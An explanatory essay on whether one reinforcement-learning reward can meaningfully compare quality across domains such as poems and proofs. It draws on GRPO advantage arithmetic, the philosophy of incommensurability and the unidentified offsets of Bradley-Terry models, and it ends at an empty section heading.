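# Is quality on a poem commensurable with quality on a proof for a single reward score?

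## How can one number score both a poem and a proof?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible response and draws one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set in two phases. Pretraining fits the parameters to a very large body of existing text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and follows instructions. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, an outside source scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and the score its *reward*.

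The reward is a single number whatever the task. A short poem about a goldfish and a proof that there are infinitely many primes each get one, and both numbers are used to update the same parameters. Developers work this way because they want one model that is good at everything. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) argue in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* that real deployments need a single model strong in mathematics, code, question answering and open-ended writing, rather than a collection of specialists. Each of these areas is a domain, meaning a family of tasks judged by the same standard. One common way to get such a model is to train it on all the domains together and add up the rewards.

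Adding poem scores to proof scores assumes that a point on a poem is worth a definite number of points on a proof. If a common unit measures both kinds of quality, they are *commensurable* and the sum has a clear meaning. If no such unit exists, training can still use the sum, but something other than the poems and proofs determines how much a poem point is worth.

### Where the scores come from

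Proofs are easier to score than poems because a program can check them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes scoring functions that return 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In one example, the problem is to sum all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Programs like these are called *verifiers*. Checking only the last line isn't enough for a full proof, since a true conclusion can follow a faulty argument, but if the model writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step. The score is still 1 or 0, so a clumsy valid proof scores the same as an elegant one.

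No comparable program exists for poems. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, writing tasks are difficult to score because quality is either inherently subjective or depends on several requirements at once, which right-or-wrong matching cannot separate. Developers therefore either train a model on people's choices or ask an existing model to judge the writing.

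In the older approach, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. The *Bradley-Terry model* links choices to scores by assuming that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are a and b, the chance of preferring the first is σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding the same constant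 to all the scores for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences.

The alternative is an *AI judge*, a language model that receives the response along with marking instructions. Depending on the instructions, it may give a mark out of ten, compare two responses, or check the response against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as splitting quality into explicit criteria, which a judge assesses one by one and a formula combines into a single reward. Somebody has to choose the weights in that formula. One prompt for generating science rubrics, which Lambert reproduces, allows weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A rubric for poems would likewise need weights that set how much good imagery makes up for broken metre, even before anyone compares a poem with a proof.

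Judges of this kind can teach a model to write better. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model on pairwise rewards without any human preference data, and human readers preferred its creative writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a judge can tell better fiction from worse. But no one asked the judge or the readers how much a given improvement in fiction is worth in mathematics, so the result provides no evidence about that.

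### One training step

A batch might contain two prompts, one for a poem and one for a proof. The policy samples four responses to each. An AI judge scores the poems 5, 6, 8 and 5 out of ten. A verifier checks the proofs and returns 0, 1, 0 and 0.

The algorithm now has to turn these eight numbers into a change of parameters. Lambert reduces the rule to the product of a direction and a number. Moving the parameters in that direction makes a given response more likely, and the number measures how good the response was. If the number is positive, the update makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The size of the number scales the change.

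The raw reward could serve as that number, but then every poem would receive a positive push, including the two weakest, and the better ones would pull ahead only on average over many noisy steps. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline and use the difference, the *advantage*. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the policy's own attempts: it samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each against the group's mean. GRPO in its original form also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Lambert sets out a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves this division out, and on that plainer rule the batch looks like this:

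| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, mark out of 10 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Poem, advantage | −1 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Proof, mark 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Proof, advantage | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The best poem has an advantage of 2, and the only valid proof has an advantage of 0.75. The poem's multiplier is more than two and a half times the proof's, and both updates change the same parameters.

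That ratio comes from the marking scales, not from the poem or the proof. Suppose the instructions had asked the judge for a mark between 0 and 1, and the judge had reached the same verdicts: 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The mean would be 0.6 and the best poem's advantage would be 0.2. The proof would then have the larger multiplier, by a factor of almost four, even though the texts and the judge's opinion of them were the same. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 can never produce an advantage as large as 1, whereas a ten-point judge can produce one of 7.5 in a group of four if it gives one poem full marks and the rest nothing.

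The size of the push depends on more than the advantage. Some responses move the parameters further than others with the same advantage, and length can matter too. Lambert compares ways of averaging over *tokens*, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. A long proof has more influence than a short poem with the same advantage if every token in the batch counts equally, but not if every response counts equally. These details change the ratio between the two pushes but don't make it any better justified.

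Many training runs also include a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its response probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength. Zhao explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score, where its scores are more trustworthy. According to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models now drop the penalty, partly because their rewards are harder to exploit, and Ding and colleagues set it to zero. Where developers keep it, the marking scale matters here as well. If they multiply all the poem marks by ten and leave β unchanged, the penalty becomes ten times smaller relative to the possible gain in marks from a better poem.

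### Offset, unit and exchange rate

The two basic changes to a marking scale are addition and multiplication. If a lenient judge adds ten points to every poem, the marks become 15, 16, 18 and 15 and the mean rises to 16, but the advantages are still −1, 0, 2 and −1. A constant added to every score for one prompt or one domain is an *offset*, and it has no effect in this step. Multiplying every mark by ten, to give marks out of a hundred, would raise the best poem's advantage from 2 to 20. The size of one point of score in a domain is that domain's *unit*, and the update depends on it directly.

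In *Harmony in Diversity*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the quantity that training tries to raise as a weighted sum of each domain's average reward. Each domain has its own scorer, and its weight is its share of the prompts. For a batch that is half poems and half proofs, the quantity is half the average poem score plus half the average proof score.

Suppose a change to the policy raises its success rate on proofs from 0.25 to 0.75, which adds 0.25 to the sum. If the same change lowers the average poem mark from 6 to 5.5, the sum falls by 0.25, and training favors neither the old policy nor the new one. Half a mark on poems offsets a tripling of the rate of valid proofs. The *exchange rate* between the domains is how much improvement in one makes up for a given loss in the other, and it depends on the scale of the marks. If poems were marked from 0 to 1, each mark on the old scale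 would count a tenth as much, so the same improvement in proofs would offset a fall in the average poem mark from 0.6 to 0.1, which is a fall from 6 to 1 on the old scale.

The mix of prompts also changes the exchange rate. With three proof prompts for every poem prompt, the same gain in proofs balances a loss of 1.5 poem marks instead of half a mark. A developer can undo the effect of a marking scale by changing the mix, or vice versa. But as long as the developer adds the two rewards together, the scales and the mix set an exchange rate, whether or not anyone thought about it.

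It is easy to overlook whether scores are comparable across tasks when every scorer is a verifier. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes joint training on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, with the same objective for all six and only the way the reward is computed changing between them. Nearly all the rewards are 0 or 1, so a point usually means one more solved problem. This is a natural convention, but it gives a solved logic puzzle the same value as a solved mathematics problem, however much they differ in difficulty or usefulness.

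Creative writing fits the convention even less well. Ding and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing. A mathematical answer earned 1 or 0, and a program earned the fraction of tests it passed. For writing, an AI judge compared the response with a reference text and gave it 1 if it was better, 0.5 if the two were comparable and 0 if it was worse. All the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no domain dominates merely because its scale is larger. But a 1 in mathematics means that the answer is correct, while a 1 in writing means that the response beat one particular text, and the same poem would earn less against a stronger one. For half of the writing prompts, the researchers replaced the reference with a new text from the same large model that served as judge. These choices affect how easily a poem earns a point, and therefore the exchange rate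 between writing and mathematics.

### What a single score seems to compare

Once every response carries a number, any two responses look comparable. The evidence behind the comparison varies a great deal.

The poem that scored 8 and the poem that scored 6 answer the same prompt, and one judge scored both under the same instructions. The judge may judge poetry badly, but it applied one standard to both poems. Reward models have a similar basis, since they learn from people's choices between responses to the same prompt.

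A *level comparison* ranks a response in one domain against a response in another. In the example, taking the scores literally would rank the weakest poem, at 5, above the valid proof, at 1. The people who set up the judge and the verifier didn't intend that ranking, and neither the judge nor the verifier scored both texts. The same problem can arise within a domain. If a reward model gives 3 to a haiku and 2 to a ballad written for another prompt, the difference may reflect only the arbitrary zero that Zhao describes.

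A *gain comparison* weighs one improvement against another, such as raising the average poem score from 6 to 7 against raising the success rate on proofs from 0.25 to 0.5. A developer can compare gains without comparing levels of quality. They might think it makes no sense to call a poem better or worse than a proof, yet be sure that doubling the rate of valid proofs matters more for a given product than turning dull verse into competent verse.

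Comparing gains in two domains requires knowing only their units, while comparing levels also requires knowing their offsets. The same is true of thermometers. To tell which of two rooms warmed up more, one needs to know the size of a degree on each thermometer, but not where its zero is. To tell which room is warmer, one needs both. The training step above needed the units but did not use the offsets. Two thermometers can be checked against a common physical scale, but the only thing connecting the judge's marks to the verifier's was the instruction to mark out of ten.

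## Is a poem ever better than a proof?

A reader who knows both poetry and mathematics may still be unable to say whether a particular poem is better than a particular proof. The reader may first need to know what the texts are being judged for, which a developer can settle by stating a purpose. But even with a purpose, the reader may think carefully and find that neither text is better. Philosophers disagree about whether this second difficulty can be overcome.

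### Better as what?

Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) traces the first difficulty to the logic of the word "good". Two people can separately establish the facts that make something a red car: one sees a red object in the distance, and a color-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. They can't identify a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car", because what counts as good depends on the kind of thing in question. Geach calls adjectives like this *attributive* and concludes that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad". On this account, calling a poem good means that it is good as a poem, and the same holds for a proof.

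On this account, "good" has a single meaning. Geach compares it with "the square of". Squaring doubles 2 and triples 3, so no single multiplier works for every number, yet each number has a definite square. Similarly, no one description fits all good things, but the kind of thing determines the standard for calling it good.

A good member of a narrow kind is also not necessarily a good member of a wider kind. Geach notes that a tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act. A reward scores both poems and proofs as responses, but a good poem is a bad response if the user asked for a proof. Geach thought that some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", are too empty to supply a standard of goodness. "Response" is nearly as empty until someone specifies what the responses are for.

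Chang argues in the *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on incommensurability that every comparison is made in terms of some consideration that covers both items. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, for example, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy. A poem and a proof could be compared by their usefulness to the person who asked or by the skill they display, and these two considerations can rank the same pair in opposite orders.

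*Noncomparability* occurs when a consideration doesn't apply to both items. Chang's example is asking whether the number four is tastier than fried eggs. Asking whether a proof scans better than a poem is the same mistake. A consideration can also apply to both items and still not rank them, which is a different problem.

Lacking a ranking is not the same as lacking a common unit. Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), calls items *incomparable* if no relation such as "better", "worse" or "equally good" holds between them, and points out that incommensurable items can still be comparable. No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement plainly adds more. (Usage varies: in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, "incommensurable" describes two items of which neither is better and which are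 not equally good.)

### Extreme cases

Poems and proofs can sometimes be ranked against each other, for example by how useful they are to the person who asked for them. Say one person wanted a poem for a funeral and received one that the whole family asked to keep, while another wanted a proof for a lecture and received one whose first line is false. Hardly anyone would hesitate to call the poem more useful, and they could do so without a unit of usefulness. They could judge a good proof more useful than a bad poem in the same way.

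Chang has tried to extend comparability from cases where one item is clearly better to cases where neither is. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with somebody clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. If a small difference in a single respect can never turn comparability into incomparability, then every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. By the same argument, a series of proofs, each with one more gap than the last, would show that a superb poem is comparable with a superb proof.

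Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". The puzzle of the heap has the same form. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. If "comparable with" also has borderline cases, a series of steps that each seem harmless is just as unreliable here. The extreme cases remain convincing, but they don't settle how a good poem compares with a good proof.

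### The small-improvement argument

The standard argument that some pairs cannot be ranked uses a third item. Let P be a good poem, Q a good proof, and P+ the same poem with one weak line improved. The covering consideration, the respect in which the items are compared, stays the same throughout.

1. P is neither better nor worse than Q.
2. P+ is better than P.
3. P+ is not better than Q.
4. If P and Q were equally good, anything better than P would also be better than Q. By step 2, P+ would then be better than Q, which contradicts step 3. So P and Q are not equally good.
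5. By steps 1 and 4, P is not better than Q, not worse than Q and not equally good.

Versions of this argument go back to the 1950s. In Joseph Raz's version, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career still isn't better than the musical one. Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The first poet and the novelist seem level, and the second poet is slightly better than the first but still not better than the novelist.

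*Hard Choices* adds two safeguards. The improvement must be in the quality being compared, so attaching a dollar bill to the poem doesn't count. It must also be large enough to notice, so if the effect of mending one line falls within the reader's margin of error, the comparison should use a poem with three mended lines.

If the premises are true, no score can represent the judgements. Suppose a function s gives every text a real number, and x is better than y exactly when s(x) > s(y). By step 1, neither s(P) > s(Q) nor s(Q) > s(P), so s(P) = s(Q). By step 2, s(P+) > s(P), so s(P+) > s(Q). But then P+ is better than Q, which contradicts step 3. Rabinowicz also concludes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) that where such cases exist, even an ordinal measure, whose numbers give only positions in a ranking, is impossible.

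A score can still meet a weaker condition, that x gets a higher number than y whenever x is better than y. Scores of 5 for the poem P, 6 for the mended poem P+ and 7 for the proof Q meet this condition, because the only positive judgement in the example is that P+ is better than P. But they also rank the proof above both poems, a judgement nobody made. A reward can agree with every preference people express and still contain rankings they would reject.

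### Four readings of the missing ranking

Philosophers offer at least four explanations of why neither text seems better, and each has different consequences for a score.

Raz's explanation is *incomparability*, which Constantinescu (2011) describes in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* as the view that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all simply false of the pair. Chang's main objection is that people choose between careers for reasons, and sometimes rightly conclude that they have most reason to take one. If the careers were incomparable, it is unclear what could support that conclusion. Raz answers that a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, but wanting the pear makes it rational to take the pear. Chang responds that if the desire bore on the comparison from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it did not, he has switched to a new question. Hsieh (2007), in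 *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that choice between incomparable options can be justified, on grounds meant to be acceptable even to those who think that choice rests on comparison. If Raz is right that the texts are incomparable and Chang is right about choice, a developer deciding how much poems count cannot justify any weight by the merits of the texts.

Chang's own explanation is *parity*, a fourth way for two items to compare, besides better, worse and equal. Lemon sorbet and apple pie differ in tastiness, but the difference doesn't favor either dessert. Chang also mentions two student papers graded B. One may be better than the other, or they may be on a par, good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't exactly equal.

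Broome objects in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that parity doesn't reflect gradual improvement. Suppose a series of proofs runs smoothly from worthless to superb, and each is compared with the same poem. As the proofs improve, their standing against the poem should improve too. But if a whole stretch of them is on a par with the poem, every proof in that stretch has the same standing, definitely neither better nor worse. Broome regards this as evidence against parity, not a refutation. Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that such smooth series are not always available, because a small change can bring in a new aspect of value or spoil the whole, as when a corrected rhyme ruins a poem's voice. This limits the reach of Broome's argument but doesn't answer it where a smooth series exists, and mending the gaps in a proof one at a time comes close to producing one.

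Broome proposes instead that "better than" is *vague*. It has borderline cases, just as some colors are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely not redder. A *sharpening* is one precise way of drawing the line, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. The poem is better than the proof on one sharpening and worse on another, so neither verdict is definitely true.

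Broome once supported this view with a *collapsing principle*, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for holidays and cares about nothing else. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which is true only if France is definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which is true only if France is not large. Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true. The vagueness reading doesn't depend on it, and Elson supports that reading too.

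Chang objects to the vagueness reading because stipulation can settle a vague question but doesn't settle these comparisons. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question by agreeing to call him bald. But a teacher who declares Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled how the paintings compare. Defenders of vagueness attribute the sense that the question is still open to high stakes, regret or the knowledge that others would decide differently. Chang chose finger paintings because so little depends on them. The same test applies to rewards when a developer fixes the value of a poem point by decree. It seems that people who know this can still sensibly ask whether the value is right, which favors Chang, though they may only be asking whether it lies in the acceptable range.

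The last explanation is *ignorance*, meaning that one text is better or the two are exactly equal, but nobody can tell which. *Hard Choices* counters with cases in which the judge can hardly be wrong, such as what tastes better to them right now. Someone who finds neither a sorbet nor a pie tastier may say the same after whipped cream has improved the pie, and they don't seem to be missing any hidden fact about the desserts.

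Unlike with taste, a judge who reads a proof today has no special authority over its usefulness, since whether it helped a student may depend on an exam next month. Some missing rankings of poems and proofs are therefore probably due to ignorance, and better information would supply them. Chang doubts that it would supply them all, since it is hard to believe that every pair of careers has a precise point at which one more dollar of salary makes one of them better. On the other side, the Stanford Encyclopedia cites philosophers who hold that the logic of comparatives guarantees that, of any two items, one is at least as good as the other. If they are right, at least one of the small-improvement judgements is not strictly true, however natural it sounds.

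### Better as a poem than that is as a proof

A reader who won't call the poem better than the proof may still say that it is better as a poem than the proof is as a proof. This avoids ranking the two directly by comparing where each stands among works of its own kind. Ordinary language allows some such comparisons. Doetjes, in *Incommensurability*, discusses "Marilyn is more beautiful than she is intelligent", which linguists have accepted, alongside the much odder claim that one book is heavier than another is old.

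Bale (2008), in *A universal scale of comparison*, gives such sentences an exact meaning. He ranks the members of each class, putting ties on one level, and gives each level a number between 0 and 1, which is the number of levels at or below it divided by the total number of levels. In his example, a committee has ten members with no ties. Betty is the second most beautiful, so her position is 9/10, and Heather is the fifth most intelligent, at 6/10. It is therefore true that Betty is more beautiful for a committee member than Heather is intelligent. Adding five members who tie with existing ones would not change these positions, because the rule counts levels, not individuals as a percentile does.

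The rule yields a number for any poem and any proof, but the number depends on the class of texts used for comparison. A competent sonnet may rank near the top of a class of school exercises and near the bottom of a class of anthologized poems, and the language doesn't determine which class to use. The best member of every class scores 1, so the rule cannot represent the best available poem as a greater achievement than the best available proof. It also counts each step between neighboring levels the same, however large the difference in quality. Finally, it requires a complete ranking within each class, although a haiku and a ballad may be incomparable for the same reasons as a poem and a proof.

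The method can give odd results. In the batch from the previous section, the judge gave the poems 5, 6, 8 and 5, which makes three levels, at 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The verifier gave the proofs 0, 1, 0 and 0, which makes two levels, at 1/2 and 1. The best poem therefore ties with the valid proof, and each invalid proof, at 1/2, outranks the two weakest poems, at 1/3. Bale warns that the method works well only if ties are few compared with levels, and a verifier with two verdicts is close to the worst case.

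### Scoring with more than one function

A set of functions can represent a ranking with gaps, even though a single function cannot. One item counts as at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. If some functions give the first item a higher value and others give the second a higher value, the ranking has a gap between them.

Suppose people agree that a valid proof is worth 10 and that a poem is worth its mark out of ten multiplied by some number w. They agree that w lies between 2 and 4, but on nothing more precise. Each value of w gives one function in the set. Because a poem's worth rises steadily with w, we only need to check w = 2 and w = 4.

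| Poem's mark | Worth if w = 2 | Worth if w = 4 | Against a valid proof, worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | worse |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | no ranking |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | no ranking |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | better |

The middle rows reproduce the small-improvement argument. The poem marked 4 is better than the poem marked 3 on every function, yet neither is definitely better or worse than the proof. The outer rows reproduce the extreme cases.

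Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that this device is general. They dropped the usual assumption that a person can rank every pair of gambles, but kept transitivity, continuity, and independence (mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes their order). Any such preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions, where one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. If the person can rank every pair, one function is enough, and the result reduces to ordinary expected utility.

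The mathematics allows several interpretations of the functions. If the gap is vagueness, each function is one way of making "better" precise. If it is ignorance, one function is correct and nobody knows which. Rabinowicz's theory of value, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, suggests another interpretation. On this theory, one item is better than another when preferring it is rationally required, and two items are on a par when either preference is rationally permitted. Each function then represents one permissible set of preferences.

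### Can a gap lead to a loss?

A single function has a practical advantage, because an agent who always follows it cannot trade its way down to something worse, as an agent who leaves some pairs unranked can. For example, a magazine editor has filled the one free page with the poem marked 4, and a contributor offers the valid proof instead. The editor ranks neither above the other and accepts. The contributor then offers the poem marked 3 in place of the proof, and the editor accepts for the same reason. The page now holds a poem that is worse on every function than the original.

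The gaps make this loss possible but not inevitable, since the editor could have refused either swap. An agent with circular preferences is worse off. If it has X, and prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, it wants to trade X for Y and then Y for Z, which leaves it with something it likes less than what it had.

Broome discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student first turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain in order to stay, then the next day gives up staying for a more dangerous journey. Broome asks whether the student did anything wrong. If staying is definitely neither better nor worse than either journey, Broome can find no choice that was clearly wrong. But suppose it is vague whether staying is better or worse. Then, on every way of making "better"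 precise, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey, so one of the two choices was a mistake, even if nothing determines which.

With the editor's numbers, giving up the better poem for the proof makes sense only if 4w is at most 10, so w can be no more than 2.5. Giving up the proof for the worse poem makes sense only if 3w is at least 10, so w must be at least 3.33. No value of w meets both conditions.

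Chang accepts the description but denies that the loss is a fault. A person who moves from banking to interior design and then back to a banking job without the bonus may have been rational at each step. Chang thinks hard choices leave room for this freedom to change direction. The defense is more persuasive for a person shaping a life than for an editor, who gains nothing from changing course.

Another protection is to remember the options already turned down and never accept anything worse than one of them. Elson argues for a rule of this kind, and Broome objects with a variant of the story in which both journeys are definitely better than staying. If the student wrongly stays on the first day, they should still take the dangerous journey on the second, but the rule forbids it. Restricting the rule to choices between unranked options would let the student correct a clear mistake, but Broome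 thinks past choices need not bind the student even in those cases.

### What a single reward presupposes

Training as described in the previous section never compares a poem with a proof, but it does rank policies, because it weighs gains on poems against gains on proofs. The small-improvement argument also applies to policies. Suppose one policy writes better poems and another writes better proofs, and neither is better overall for the people who use them. If slightly improving the first policy's poems still doesn't make it better overall than the second, no single number can represent how good the policies are.

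A scalar reward ranks the policies anyway, by fixing one value of w. If the gaps come from ignorance, that value estimates something real, and evidence about users could improve the estimate. If they come from vagueness, any w between 2 and 4 is defensible and 5 is a mistake, so the developer chooses within limits set by the values being compared. On Chang's view the limits are similar, but the reward puts one policy ahead, or makes the two exactly equal, when they are on a par. Chang thinks a person facing such a choice can create a reason for one option by committing to it, but it is doubtful that a company can do this on behalf of millions of users. On Raz's view the policies are incomparable, so the reward imposes a ranking where none exists.

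Keeping w fixed does protect against the editor's loss. A developer who set w to 2 in one training run and 4 in the next could trade good poems for proofs and then trade the proofs back for worse poems, even though both values are within the defensible range.

Even a complete ranking would not determine the reward. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, and the *reward hypothesis*, which a later section examines, is the claim that any goal can be expressed this way. Averages depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. Rast (2024), in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*, argues that different dimensions of betterness may have different types of scale, so poems might allow only a ranking, while other goods also allow measured distances. Suppose a poem is better than a worthless proof and worse than a valid one. If the proofs score 0 and 1, the poem could score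 0.4 or 0.6. A policy that produces each proof half the time averages 0.5. A policy that always writes the poem earns less than that if the poem scores 0.4 and more if it scores 0.6, though both scores fit the same ranking.

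## Can comparisons within each task fix the scores between tasks?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often judges prefer one text to another determines the distance between their scores, which a ranking alone can't do. If judges compare many poems with each other and many proofs with each other, every text gets a score, but the gap between a poem and a proof has no definite meaning because the choices don't determine the offset between the two domains. The unit is a separate problem, even within a domain, because a point of score measures how far judges agree, and they may agree strongly about small differences in quality.

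### Why the offset stays free

The *comparison graph* has a point for each text and a line between any two texts that someone has compared. A *component* is a group of texts linked to each other, directly or through other texts, and to no text outside the group. If judges compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, no component contains both a poem and a proof.

Let s_i be the score of text i, and let w_ij be the number of times judges preferred i to j. The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to all the recorded choices together:

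L(s) = ∏ σ(s_i − s_j)^(w_ij)

The product runs over all compared pairs, in both orders. Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximize L.

Now add a constant c to every score in one component and leave all the other scores alone. Each factor in L belongs to a pair that somebody compared, and there are only two cases:

- Both texts lie in the component. Their difference is (s_i + c) − (s_j + c) = s_i − s_j, so the factor doesn't change.
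- Both texts lie outside it. Neither score has moved, so the factor doesn't change.

A pair with one text inside the component and one outside has no factor in L, because a comparison between them would have put both in the same component. L is therefore the same for every value of c.

This proof holds for any number of comparisons. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, conclude that "no amount of data" can rank two items from groups that nobody compared with each other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes the same point with strengths, which are the exponentials of scores. Doubling every strength in one group adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to every score in that group without changing the likelihood.

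Within a component, the data fix the differences between scores. Under the model, the difference between two scores equals the *log-odds* of the choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that choice. Differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so one score in a component determines all the others. With k components there are therefore k free constants. One of them doesn't matter, because adding the same number to every score changes no comparison. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways to remove it, such as making all the scores sum to zero. The other k − 1 constants are offsets between components, and they determine every comparison of levels between components.

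For example, suppose ten judges compare two poems, and six prefer poem A to poem B. A hundred judges compare a valid proof with an invalid one, and 99 prefer the valid proof. The best-fitting score gaps are ln(6/4) = 0.41 for the poems and ln(99/1) = 4.60 for the proofs. All three columns below have these gaps, so they have the same likelihood.

| | Poems + 0 | Poems + 2 | Poems + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
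| Poem A | 0.41 | 2.41 | 10.41 |
| Poem B | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Valid proof | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Invalid proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The valid proof scores higher than both poems in the first two columns and lower than both in the last. The 110 judgements support each column equally well.

Data for training reward models usually fall into far more than two components. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that each response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. Each pair is then its own component, so a data set of 100,000 responses has 50,000 components and 49,999 free offsets. Most of those offsets separate one poem prompt from another or one proof prompt from another. The paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The items compared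 there are the models themselves, and 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons.

### Connected is not enough

A few comparisons between poems and proofs would join the two components, but the scores might still have no finite estimate. Suppose five judges compare poem A with the valid proof and all choose the proof. If the proof leads by d points, the probability of this result is σ(d)^5, which is 0.53 for a lead of 2 and 0.97 for a lead of 5, and keeps rising as d grows. Raising both proofs' scores by the same amount changes no other factor in the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum and the size of the lead can't be estimated. If one of the five had chosen the poem, the best estimate of the lead would be ln 4, or 1.39.

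The exact requirement goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. As Bong and Rinaldo state it, *Ford's condition* requires that however the items are divided into two nonempty groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition in terms of a graph with arrows drawn from winners to losers. The graph must be *strongly connected*, meaning that every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Once a convention has removed the harmless constant, Ford's condition is necessary and sufficient for finite, unique estimates.

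Plain connectedness does not depend on who won. It guarantees that the true choice probabilities, if known, would determine the scores up to one constant. Ford's condition concerns the choices that judges actually made. A simple way to meet it is to have a connected graph and at least one win in each direction for every compared pair. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses this approach in a proof.

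Proofs are especially likely to violate the condition. In a Bradley-Terry model, 99% agreement gives a score gap of 4.6 and 99.9% agreement gives 6.9, but unanimous agreement gives no finite gap. A verifier that always prefers a valid proof to an invalid one therefore never produces a finite gap, however many times it runs.

Statisticians can force a finite answer by adding a penalty on large scores, known as *ridge* regularization, or a prior distribution over scores. Fang and colleagues note that this yields a unique solution whatever the outcomes. This holds even when the graph is disconnected, because the penalty sets the missing offset. The penalty is the sum of the squared scores times a small constant. Shifting all of a component's scores equally doesn't affect the likelihood, so the penalty alone determines the shift, and it is smallest when each component averages zero. In the example,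 the poems get about 0.2 and −0.2 and the proofs about 2.3 and −2.3. The penalty therefore makes the average poem in the data tie with the average proof, though no judge expressed that opinion.

This way of setting the offset also makes the scores depend on which texts are in the data. If we add a third proof that loses to the invalid one 99% of the time, the three proofs score about 4.6, 0 and −4.6. The invalid proof rises from −2.3 to 0, which moves it from below poem B, at −0.2, to above it.

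A different zero comes from how people collect the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent. A response's score can then be the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A poem three times as common among winners as among losers scores ln 3, or about 1.1, and a poem equally common in both scores zero. This zero has a clear meaning for each prompt, but it is relative to the other responses to that prompt, so a mediocre poem among bad ones can outscore a fine proof among excellent ones.

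### What one point measures

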